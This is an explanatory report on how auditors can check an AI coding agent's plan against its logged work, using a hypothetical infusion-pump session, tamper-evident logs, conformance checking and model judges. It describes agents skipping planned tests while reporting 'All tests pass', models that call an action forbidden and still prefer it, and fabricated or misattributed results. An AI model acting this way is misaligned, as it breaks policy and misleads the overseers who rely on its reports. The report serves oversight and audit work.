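Even if the plan's direct effect really did drop, the model could still use the plan at a later step because it was still in the prompt. The plan may also have influenced the agent's earlier steps. If the pump plan sends the agent to the dosing module, both versions include everything the agent reads there from then on, even though the agent might never have opened the module without the plan.

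A small contrast can still accompany a large effect on behaviour, because two nearly parallel hidden states can lead to different actions if the agent is close to undecided. The replay can't show whether this happened, since Mehta and Datta discarded the model's output.

They looked for a link between the contrast and behaviour in 31 sessions that a model judged to have departed from the plan. In 74.2% of them, the contrast dropped below 0.05 before the first judged departure. This order could occur even if the two were unrelated, because the contrast usually falls early and departures can come at any time afterwards.

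The hidden states do contain some information about the plan's influence. On unseen tasks, a probe explained 85% of the variation in the contrast, compared with 58% for the step number alone. Mehta and Datta call this result exploratory because they chose the probe's layer after looking at all their data. Shifting the hidden states along the measured direction didn't reliably improve the agent's success.

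In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened the agent's history to its standing instructions and the four most recent messages. The success rate fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. It was 20.7% when they also kept the plan exchange, and reminders of the plan raised it only to 24.7%. Deleting old messages also removes observations and results, which the agent apparently needed more than the plan. But they no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't calculate how much of any difference was due to chance.

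### Information that doesn't settle the action

A good probe might show that a planned step was still represented in the agent's internal activity just before the agent skipped it. Two other studies suggest that this would tell us little about why the agent skipped it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to collect a key and pass through a locked door. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from just before the reasoning and just after it, when the model was about to act. These are the shares of correct predictions for situations the probes hadn't seen:

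| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's position to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

As the model reasoned, its hidden states became less informative about the maze, but its actions fitted the decoded information better. Okcu and colleagues measure the fit with the *belief-action gap*, the expected value of the best action, given what the probes decoded, minus the expected value of the action the model took. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 over 3,194 decisions.

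The size of that fall is uncertain because the researchers calculated the gap by inferring how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. These inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves. Three cases show a gap without relying on the inferred values. In each, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked by a wall and moved into the wall anyway.

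*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a setting closer to office work. It tested three open models on scenarios in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy, such as a requirement for review or consent. Each model judged the call as ALLOW or BLOCK in one version of a scenario and chose among several calls in the other. Out of 60 scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred to make the call in 16, Mistral-Small-3.2 in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

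The relevant information was still present in the models' hidden states when they chose. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from the judging task and applied it unchanged to the choosing task. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a forbidden case above a permitted one 76% to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. "Preferred" here means that the model gave the forbidden call a higher probability than the alternatives, not that it was observed carrying out the call.

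On the pump project, the policy might forbid changing the shared settings file without approval. The agent could correctly tell an engineer that this is forbidden, then make an unapproved change an hour later. Its answer would show that it can recognise the rule, and a probe of its internal activity might show the same, but neither would show that the rule governs what it does.

### Words moved the action more than hidden states did

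Both groups also intervened to see what would change the action. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one maze decision and added reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the prompt's original move 13–17%.

When the researchers added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The claim was a much blunter edit than the hand-written doubts that had little effect on the email assistant in the blackmail experiment, which may explain the difference.

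Editing the hidden states for up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning had far less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction. Completely replacing them with the states from another decision redirected the move in at most 20.8% of cases.

This result doesn't prove the hidden states were irrelevant, because the edits left all the earlier reasoning in place and the model could still draw on it. The researchers had also chosen the edit location because a probe there could predict how firmly the model had decided, rather than which move it had chosen.

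In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the written verdict mattered more than the internal state that produced it. Shifting a model's hidden states in one direction strongly moved its judgment towards BLOCK, but had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on its choice of action as an equally strong shift in a direction derived from the action choice itself. But when they put a BLOCK verdict in the prompt as text, all three models became much less inclined to make the forbidden call. In Mistral, replacing the hidden state behind a verdict strongly affected the later action only when it changed the written verdict from one label to the other.

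If plans work the same way, a plan affects the agent's later behaviour through its text, and the hidden states behind it matter mainly because they produced that text. That would be a reason to test causal faithfulness by swapping the plan's text. This is only an analogy, though, since a one-word verdict is much simpler than a plan and none of these models was writing software.

Okcu and colleagues also found that a model can settle on a decision long before stating it. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated its decision, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. So when an agent writes "I'll follow the plan and run the full suite," it may have already made the decision, and the sentence may have played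 no part in it. Earlier reasoning could still have shaped the choice.

### What an auditor can use today

Written reasoning is easier to use than internal activity, provided the model's developer makes it available. An auditor can treat it as a statement the agent made at the time. If the agent writes "I'll skip the full suite because it takes too long" and the log confirms that no full run took place, that is strong evidence of a deliberate omission. "Following step 4 of the plan" is much weaker evidence that the plan caused anything, because the agent could write it whatever the real cause was.

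To examine hidden states, an auditor needs the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it computes. Chen and colleagues used open models partly for this reason. A manufacturer whose agent runs on Claude or GPT through the developer's service normally can't record hidden states, so only the developer could do this analysis. The manufacturer would have to rely on the developer's account of evidence it couldn't check itself.

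With an open model, the developer wouldn't have to record hidden states during the work. Anyone who has the weights and the exact text of a session can recompute them by feeding the text back in, apart from small numerical differences. Because the text already contains the results of the agent's random choices, this method examines the run that actually happened, whereas rerunning the session might produce a different one.

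The auditor has no tested way to interpret the numbers. Mehta and Datta warn that their results don't cover software engineering, and no contrast value is known to show that an agent used its plan. To establish one for the pump agent, somebody would need many coding sessions in which swapping experiments had already shown whether the plan mattered. They would have to repeat the work for each new model, because a probe fitted to one model's hidden states doesn't carry over to another's.

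With access to the weights, the auditor may find it more practical to measure the probability of the recorded action than to examine the hidden states. The auditor could replay the pump session up to the test command, with and without the plan, and compare how likely the model was to issue that command. If the probability of running only the new test were 60% in both versions, the plan's presence would have made no direct difference at that step. The comparison would still miss any earlier influence, such as the plan leading the agent to open a file that now appears in both versions.

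## What records must be kept so that a plan can be checked?

Replaying a session with and without its plan requires a record of the plan, the exact text of the session and the model version. Simpler checks require most of the same records. Harnesses don't reliably keep them by default, so a manufacturer has to decide what to save and where before the work starts.

### The minimum

To compare a plan with the work, an inspector needs six records:

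| Record | What the inspector can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The plan as first written, with its time | Whether the agent wrote it before the work or afterwards |
| Every revision, with its time | Whether a missing step was a change of plan or an omission |
| The full execution log, with results | Which steps took place and how they turned out |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools | What produced the work, and whether a new session is a fair comparison |
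| The resulting code change | Whether the logged tests ran on the code that the manufacturer shipped |
| Human approvals, in order | Which version of the plan a person approved, and whether work had already begun |

Medical device makers already keep rough equivalents of several of these records in the design history file. An agent's log needs the complete output of each command, because a line such as "1 passed" doesn't show which test ran. It needs the agent's instructions as well as the model's name, because a developer can edit a file like AGENTS.md between two sessions on the same day.

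### What a hash and a signature prove

A *content hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an engineer hashes the pump agent's plan and gives the hash to a colleague, an inspector can hash the filed plan a year later and compare the two hashes to see whether the plan has changed.

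Checking a plan against its hash fails if the person who alters the plan can also replace the hash. A *digital signature* makes that harder. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. A program uses the file's hash and the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content.

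A signature doesn't show when the plan was signed, because the signer could have typed any date. An outside timestamping service can supply an independent date by signing a hash of the plan together with the current time, without seeing the plan. If the manufacturer gets this timestamp before the agent's first edit, the inspector knows that the plan existed by then, but not that it was the only plan.

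A log keeps growing, so software often protects it with a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 4 of the pump log from "Ran only the new test" to "Ran the full test suite", its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so a copy of the latest hash must be kept somewhere they can't change it.

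Hashes also help with approvals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. One email went out after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions had no record of a confirmation. Zhao argues that a component outside the agent's control should record approvals, and that each approval should cover the exact action. An approval of a plan could include the plan's hash, so that nobody could later attach the approval to a different version. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, would also save the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the person saw. These records would not show whether the person understood the plan.

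### A sealed record can still be false

Hashes and signatures show that a file has not changed since it was hashed or signed, but not that it is true or complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by making a harness write false records protected by its own hash chain. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash check, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28.

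A log that the agent can write to isn't independent evidence, because the agent's account and the check on it would come from the same source. The harness normally writes the execution log instead of the agent, but it can leave things out too. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

They also found that SWE-agent, the harness used in several of the studies of plan compliance, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran, so the log was still right about which commands ran, but an inspector couldn't tell from it that the agent had tried to take a planned step. Most harnesses did better. Of 365 unaltered records,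 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

The outside log recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. A manufacturer might also be able to get a copy of these messages from the model's provider. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. Their tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so they didn't test sessions that run for hours.

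### Tying a session to a commit

Even an accurate log is of little use if nobody can find the one behind a particular change. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a format that connects the two. It works as follows:

1. While the agent works, a collector attached to the harness saves a log of each session, with the prompts, reasoning, tool calls, results and replies.
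2. When somebody commits the code, the collector uploads the logs and writes a statement about that commit. The statement gives the location and hash of every log, and names the harness, its version and the person accountable. It can also list the model, the tools, the task and the guidelines that the agent received.
3. The collector signs the statement with a key that the agent can't reach.
4. Before the code moves on to the next stage, a separate gate checks the signature and the hash of each log. It blocks the change if the evidence is missing or doesn't match.

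An inspector can then start from the commit that added the dose limit and open every session the collector captured. If a tool turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer can also search in reverse, from the sessions that used the tool to the commits they affected.

The format doesn't cover all of the minimum records. It has no field for a plan, so the plan and its revisions would be somewhere among the agent's other text. It records who the reviewers were but not what they approved or when. The signature comes at the end of the work, so it can't show that the plan came first, and the inspector has to trust the times in the collector's log. A manufacturer could fill these gaps by adding data to the format's custom section, for example a hash of the original plan and a timestamp from an outside service.

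Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature doesn't make a statement true or complete, and that sessions that never reached the collector will be missing. Their sample log illustrates the first problem, apparently by accident. An agent writes a file that is supposed to limit how often customers can send orders and reports that it has added the limit, but the hash recorded for the finished file is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The sample is invented, so no agent did this. Still, a real log with the same contents would pass every signature and hash check in the gate, and somebody would have to recognise the hash to notice the problem.

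Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code, and their examples keep the logs in one of its products. They describe the design but report no results from using it, so it isn't known how many sessions the collector would miss or how often the gate would block sound work.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a specification from the coding-tool company Cursor, provides finer links. It connects a range of lines in a file to the conversation that produced them and the model that wrote them. An inspector could go straight from the line that compares the dose with the maximum to the relevant conversation. But nearly all of this is optional, and the smallest valid example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file at a certain time. The specification has no fields for plans, approvals or signatures. It allows a hash of the lines, but its example uses murmur3, a fast method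 that is suitable for finding code that has moved and was not designed to resist forgery.

None of these formats is an established standard yet. In *Agent Trace* (2026), published in April, the consultancy Thoughtworks reports early interest from teams but rates the specification only as worth assessing. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a first draft of an internet standard for checkable session records, and was due to expire in August.

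### Linking a claim to its evidence

Even the right log may contain hundreds of entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool, tried on OpenAI's Codex, that organises them around the agent's claims. An ordinary program first extracts the messages, tool calls and results from the session. A model then groups them into units of work, such as a command with its output, and groups these units into phases such as planning, editing and validation. It also adds labelled links, such as "checked by" between a change and a test, or "support" between a test result and a claim. A reviewer can start from the claim "All tests pass", follow the links to the test runs and open their output.

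In one case study, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function had to find a shortest path through a series of required points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final report mentioned only one passing run, but the graph showed that the earlier run had tested the order of the points and the later one had tested the safeguard. On the pump project, the same kind of graph could show that the only test run covered just the dose limit.

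LEDGER has a category for plans and a link for marking that a plan "frames" later work. But the link records only a model's judgment that the plan set the context, which is much weaker than showing that a different plan would have changed the work. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the underlying records visible. They present two case studies and don't measure how accurate the links are or whether reviewers catch more errors with them.

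*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing evidence in agents and provides terms for how far to trust a link. A link is *instrumented* if the harness recorded it, *inferred* if a model or person judged it afterwards, and *declared* if the agent asserted it. In the pump session, the link between the test command and its output is instrumented. A LEDGER link from that output to a claim is inferred. If the agent writes that it is following step 4 of its plan, that link is declared, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind.

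Wang and colleagues found that existing systems rarely combine detailed records with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and enforcing rules. Systems also record different things in different formats. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results to the final answer and its effects. None of the system descriptions they reviewed established that the records were protected against later changes. They also note that protecting a record doesn't ensure its links are right, since a perfectly preserved record can contain a mistaken inferred link. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, without an independent second coder, so they may have missed systems that do better.

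### What delivery platforms record by default

A record of the exact configuration of model, instructions, tools and settings is probably the hardest to get, since none of the 47 delivery platforms in Azarang's survey recorded a content hash of it by default. Of these platforms, 20 build, test and release software, and 27 run models or agents.

Many of the 27 number their versions, but his notes show that a system can change while its version number stays the same. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without creating a new deployment. Google's Vertex AI saves fixed revisions, but these contain only storage addresses, and the contents at those addresses could change. Anthropic's managed agents give one version number to the model, instructions, tools and skills together, which is more complete but still not a hash. Ollama comes closer, with a hash that covers the model's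 weights, system prompt and parameters but not the configuration of the service around them.

A manufacturer can do part of this itself by saving the instructions, tool definitions and settings in one file at the start of each session and hashing that file, but it can't hash a model that runs on someone else's servers. Azarang cites a study of nine model providers and seven hosting companies, none of which published enough information for an outsider to verify which model was running.

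Approvals were easier to find on the build platforms, 13 of which recorded by default who approved a release and when. Only 8 of the 27 model and agent platforms did. Azarang found no platform that checks whether an approval came after the evidence it was supposed to be based on, so an inspector has to compare the times by hand. One system keeps only the name of the most recent editor, who may not be the approver.

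Azarang used Claude to grade what the platforms' documentation describes, not what the platforms do. The survey has 188 grades, each made twice, with the second round blind to the first. The two rounds' grades for the configuration hash matched for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the blind round also found no platform that recorded one by default.

In his check of 30 public GitHub projects, five of the 15 that had adopted signing tools had all the promised evidence. Two others had published files for which he could find no signed statement. The seven that published only source code on the release page probably had their finished files in public package registries, which he didn't search. Their evidence may well exist, but an inspector starting from the release page wouldn't find it, because nothing connected the two.

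The other 15 were popular projects chosen whether or not they used signing tools. They generally promised less, and most either delivered it or fell one level short. One published more evidence than its procedure called for. The two rounds of grading agreed on the checkable evidence for only 19 of the 30 projects, although both identified the same five adopters as complete. The study covers ordinary software releases, so it doesn't show how well anyone documents an agent's session.

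### What full logging costs

Keeping records takes little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for their protected record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a thousand-event run would need about half a megabyte at that size, plus separate storage for the full content. An independent log takes additional space. Dai and colleagues' outside log was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Without those copies, the ratio would have been 1.08.

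Privacy is a bigger problem, because a full log contains whatever the agent read. For the pump, that could include a hospital's fault report containing patients' details. The log can also contain passwords and access keys. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a secret printed by a command enters the model's context, a route that existing secret detectors don't cover. The log then contains the secret too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Leaks on that scale suggest that secrets easily end up in files people share, though these secrets weren't in agent logs.

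Protected logs are harder to clean up because deleting a password from a sealed entry breaks the seal. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that covers hashes of the content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase old content and still verify the chain. The erasure becomes an entry of its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor can open three events out of a thousand without seeing the rest.

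Both methods have drawbacks. Once the content is gone, an inspector can see that an entry existed but can't check what it contained. A hash can also reveal a short value such as a date of birth, because anyone can hash every possible date and look for a match. So it is better to replace secrets and personal details with a marker before sealing the entry, and to leave the rest of the command's output intact.

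The law doesn't settle how long these records must be kept. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Kainan and Hershman point out that these duties cover high-risk systems in operation, and don't automatically apply to a tool that helped develop another product.

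A manufacturer that can't protect full transcripts could keep full copies of the plan, its revisions, the approvals, the commands and the test output, but only hashes of the files the agent read. An inspector could still check whether the full test suite ran. But if the agent had set the wrong maximum dose, the inspector might not be able to tell whether it had misread the requirement or read an outdated copy.

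## How can an auditor test a plan against the work, step by step?

Suppose the pump's manufacturer has kept all of those records for the dose-limit session. An auditor could then test the plan as follows:

1. Fix the version of the plan. This is normally the last version that a person approved before the first edit. If the agent explicitly replanned during the work, the auditor judges the later steps against the new plan, as the grading instructions from Oota and colleagues require.
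2. Match each planned step to entries in the execution log. The same instructions accept actions and their results as evidence that the agent completed a step, but not a mention of the step in its reasoning.
3. Label each mismatch as a skipped, reordered, substituted or added step, and note whether a recorded revision justifies it.
4. List the outcome claims in the closing report, such as "All tests pass", and find the action that verified each one.
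5. Rerun a sample of the checks on the finished code.
6. If anyone relies on the plan to control the agent, swap it for a different plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

A revision can justify a mismatch only if the agent recorded the revision before departing from the plan. If an agent skips the tests and then deletes them from its task list, the deletion documents the omission but doesn't justify it. A timely revision shows only that the agent changed the plan openly, so the auditor still has to judge whether the reason was good.

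The auditor should also decide what would count as evidence before opening the log. For step 4 of the pump plan, the rule could be "a run of every test after the last change to the code". *HarnessAudit*, the test system in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), similarly sets its checkpoints and policy rules before a run, hides them from the agents until the run ends, and takes all its evidence from channels the agents can't manipulate. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run, which would help an auditor find file changes missing from the log.

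### The pump session, labelled

| Planned step | What the log shows | Label | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dosing module | Read it | Match | Nothing |
| Write a failing test | Wrote the test after adding the limit | Reordered | Evidence that the test can fail |
| Add the limit | Added it | Match | Nothing |
| Run the full test suite | Ran only the new test | Substituted | Evidence that nothing else broke |
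| Update the link to the requirement | Updated it | Match | Nothing |

The agent recorded no revision to its plan, so neither mismatch is justified. If its closing report said "All tests pass", the auditor would find that the claim was based on running a single test.

The auditor can fill the gaps by running the full suite on the version that shipped and checking that the new test fails when the limit is removed. These checks give good evidence about the pump, but the plan still misdescribes the session.

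The plan included running the full suite and the agent didn't do it, so the auditor can see without an experiment that the manufacturer can't rely on this plan to get the suite run. A swapping experiment is more useful when the agent has run the suite in session after session and the manufacturer credits the plan.

The auditor could write up the finding in a format from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which studies how to direct users to the decisions they should have confirmed. Each entry describes one decision, its effect on the task, and the choice the agent should have returned to the user. Every factual claim needs one or two pieces of direct evidence, and each entry has a criticality label. Here the decision was to run one test instead of the full suite, and the evidence is the test command with its output.

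### Conformance checking

Companies have a similar problem. A firm might require two approvals for a large purchase and want to know how often staff skip one. *Process mining* analyzes such work using the event logs that business software keeps. *Conformance checking*, a part of process mining, compares a log with a model of how the process should run.

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main methods of conformance checking. The first derives rules from the model and tests each logged case against them. The second, *token replay*, runs the case through the model and counts the places where the replay gets stuck or leaves something unfinished. The third, *alignment*, is the current standard and finds the path through the model that is closest to what happened.

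An alignment pairs the two sequences using three kinds of move. A *synchronous move* matches a logged action with a step in the model. A *log move* is an action that the model doesn't allow at that point, and a *model move* is a required step that the log lacks. Synchronous moves normally cost nothing and the others have a cost, often 1 each. A program searches for the alignment with the lowest total cost, and fitness is then

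fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost in the worst case, where nothing matches).

In Rehse and colleagues' example, the model requires A, then B and C in either order, then D, then either E or F. One logged case runs A, C, B, E. The best alignment has four synchronous moves and one model move, for the missing D. Doing C before B does not count as a deviation because the model allows either order.

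The pump plan aligns with its log like this:

| Plan | Read | Test | Limit | – | Full suite | – | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log** | Read | – | Limit | Test | – | New test only | Link |

Three moves are synchronous, two are model moves and two are log moves, which makes 4 mismatches. If nothing matched, the five planned steps and five logged actions would make 10 mismatches, so fitness is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

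The auditor still has to pair and label the differences, because the program shows both a reordered step and a substituted step as one missing step plus one extra action. Another alignment, which matches the two "Test" entries and treats the limit as the step that moved, has the same cost of 4 as the one above. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) notes that a case can have more than one optimal alignment, so two programs could describe the same session differently and both be correct.

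An agent's plan is usually a forecast for one session, whereas most business process models, such as a purchasing procedure, set rules for thousands of cases. Plans are also usually written as lists, even where the order doesn't matter. The auditor could therefore allow the agent to update the link at any point, but should decide this before seeing the log. Departures from the plan can also be improvements. According to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), deviations in business processes can reveal good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process.

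### One session, two sets of scores

Liu and colleagues' compliance formulas and the divergence formula used for developers' sessions both depend on how finely someone sorts the actions into types. The table gives two scores for the pump session. In the first column, the five planned steps count as five types and the run of the single test counts as a sixth.

| Measure | Six types | Only read, write and execute |
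|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance | 4/5 | 1 |
| Order compliance | 3/5 | 1 |
| Phase fidelity | 5/6 | 1 |
| Combined compliance | 0.74 | 1 |
| Divergence | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alignment fitness | 0.6 | 1 |

With six types, phase compliance is 4/5 because the agent never ran the full test suite. Planned steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 first occurred at positions 1, 3, 2 and 5, so at most three of the five planned steps are in the right order, which gives 3/5 for order. Phase fidelity is 5/6 because the single-test run adds a type that wasn't in the plan. The combined score is the cube root of 4/5 × 3/5 × 5/6, or about 0.74. Divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

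With only three action types, the plan and the log are identical, so every score is perfect. A manufacturer could therefore improve its scores just by sorting actions into fewer types.

An auditor can't tell from finer sorting which mismatch is dangerous. A session missing only the full test run and a session missing only the link update have the same divergence (0.2), fitness (0.89) and combined compliance.

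The auditor can assign different penalties to the moves, as the formal definition in *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) allows. If a missing full test run carries a penalty of 10 and everything else carries a penalty of 1, fitness falls to 0.44 for the session without the test run and rises to 0.94 for the session without the link update. This ranking is more sensible, but the auditor chose the 10 based on an opinion about risk, not on anything in the log.

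For safety, it is probably simpler to write a few rules and report each one as met or broken. One rule might be that a full test run must follow every change to the dosing code. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents follow written procedures, uses checks of this kind. They can require or forbid particular tool calls and set the order of calls that depend on each other. The paper rejects two easier methods: asking a model to judge, because its verdicts vary, and checking only the final state, because that can't show whether the agent followed the procedure. In *AgentLTL* (2026), for example, two runs of an agent that answers questions about code gave the same correct answer, but only one had searched the code first.

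An auditor can also use a rule to find violations that come from the plan itself. If the agent had never planned to run the full suite, its log could match its plan exactly even though the agent broke the rule.

### How many sessions to check

An auditor can learn little about the manufacturer's other sessions from checking one. If the auditor checks 59 sessions chosen at random and finds no serious mismatch, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the sessions have one. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that all 59 would be clean is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 sessions it would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

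To support a rate below 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean sessions. A single serious mismatch among the 59 sessions raises the upper limit to about 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one serious mismatch and still support a rate below 5% should plan from the start to check 93 sessions.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every serious mismatch. If the auditor notices only half of them, 59 apparently clean sessions support a limit of about 10%, not 5%. The sessions must also come from the full list rather than the manufacturer's selection, and the result may not hold if the model, instructions or harness change.

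Even a limit of 5% would allow up to 50 bad sessions in 1,000, and the sample doesn't identify them. The auditor should therefore examine every session that changed something as dangerous as the dose limit. The auditor can also automate simple checks, such as the one for full test runs, and apply them to every session, leaving the random sample for checks that need a person.

### Using a model as the checker

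Reading hundreds of logs is slow, so many developers ask another model to do it. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide the job among several model judges. The plan-adherence judge scores how closely the actions follow each planned or replanned step, whether or not the plan was good. Other judges assess the plan's quality, the choice and use of tools, logical consistency and efficiency. Scores run from 0 to 3. The instructions define 0 and 3 strictly and the scores between them more loosely, and the judges must cite the part of the log that shows each problem.

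One of the study's examples resembles an unsupported claim that "All tests pass". An agent planned to use its search tool to look up a statistic about women in computer science. Instead of searching, it wrote that it "recalled" the statistic and based its answer on that.

People had labelled 281 errors in 59 sessions in which agents researched questions on the web. The judges together found 267 (95%), while a single judge with one general prompt found at most 154 (55%). The plan-adherence judge caught 89% of the errors in its own category, but only 52% of the errors it flagged belonged there according to the human labels. Jia and colleagues say the labels were incomplete, so the true precision of their judges is probably higher. A judge like this is useful for choosing which sessions a person should read, but not for issuing verdicts. Its scores did agree well with human scores (a kappa of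 0.77). The two people who judged the household tasks for Oota and colleagues agreed with each other much less, though the tasks and scales were different.

The same study included coding sessions, but the coding agent hadn't written explicit plans, so the plan-adherence judge has no results on software. The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may do better.

### Matching a claim to the right result

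A reported result can match a value in the agent's files that measures something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files. One paper reported the number of extra operations a method needed, but the matching value in the files was the time a step had taken in seconds.

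Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two ways of catching this. The first is a rule-based checker that searches the agent's result files for the number in the claim and scores each match by how many words its label shares with the claim. It repeats the search with slightly altered numbers and certifies the claim only if none of them scores as high. The second gives the model Claude Opus 5.5 the claim and the three best matches.

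| | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims it accepted, of 94 | 51 | 91 |
| Unsupported claims it accepted, of 53 | 7 | 19 |

The first row covers only claims that the researchers hadn't used to adjust any method, while the second covers all the labelled claims. All 19 of the model's mistakes involved numbers from the wrong source. Of the 52 claims that both methods accepted, 51 were supported.

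In a new set of papers, 19 of the 31 claims that the checker declined to certify were in fact supported. An auditor therefore needs to keep "not verified" separate from "false", and a person should review the claims marked "not verified". For the pump, a rule-based program could check whether a reported test count appears in the output of a run on the final version. If the count appears only in an earlier run, the program should mark the claim "not verified".

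The choice of judge can greatly change the results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. The second model also ran in a different harness, so the model alone may not explain the difference. A manufacturer that reports a pass rate should name the judge and its setup.

### When the checker sees only a summary

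A judge that does well on full logs may be given a shorter version in practice. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested seven models on four benchmarks. They took sessions that a model had judged correctly and showed it the same sessions with some detail hidden.

| What they hid | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several actions behind one larger action | 31.0% |
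| Work that the agent delegated to another agent | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

A lost verdict could be a wrong answer or no usable answer, and the instructions strongly affected which. When several actions were hidden behind one, models that only gave a verdict were wrong in 15.8% of cases and gave no verdict in 0.7%. Models told to identify their evidence first were wrong in 10.6% and gave no verdict in 24.0%. They lost more verdicts in total, but an auditor should probably prefer them, because someone will check the log when a verdict is missing but not when it is wrong.

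Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but a high rate was expected because the models had already judged the full record correctly once. A smaller experiment with two models is more informative. Asking again with the same reduced record recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts, so some of the losses occurred because the models' verdicts varied between attempts. Adding only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34–54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74–83%. A summary saying that the pump agent "ran tests" lacks detail in the same way as the list of names. The checker needs the command and its output to discover that only one test ran.

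### What human reviewers do

Developers don't necessarily read the log either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers relied heavily on the agent's plan when they reviewed finished work, and treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." The developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and rarely watched it work.

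Some developers were much stricter, and one read and approved every line. Developers also put a lot of effort into writing plans with their agents, partly to reduce the reviewing later. That makes sense if agents follow their plans, but the experiments on plans that agents wrote themselves suggest agents often don't. Most of these developers gave their agents small tasks, where a quick look may be good enough. The interviews date from mid-2025 and can't show how common any of these habits is.

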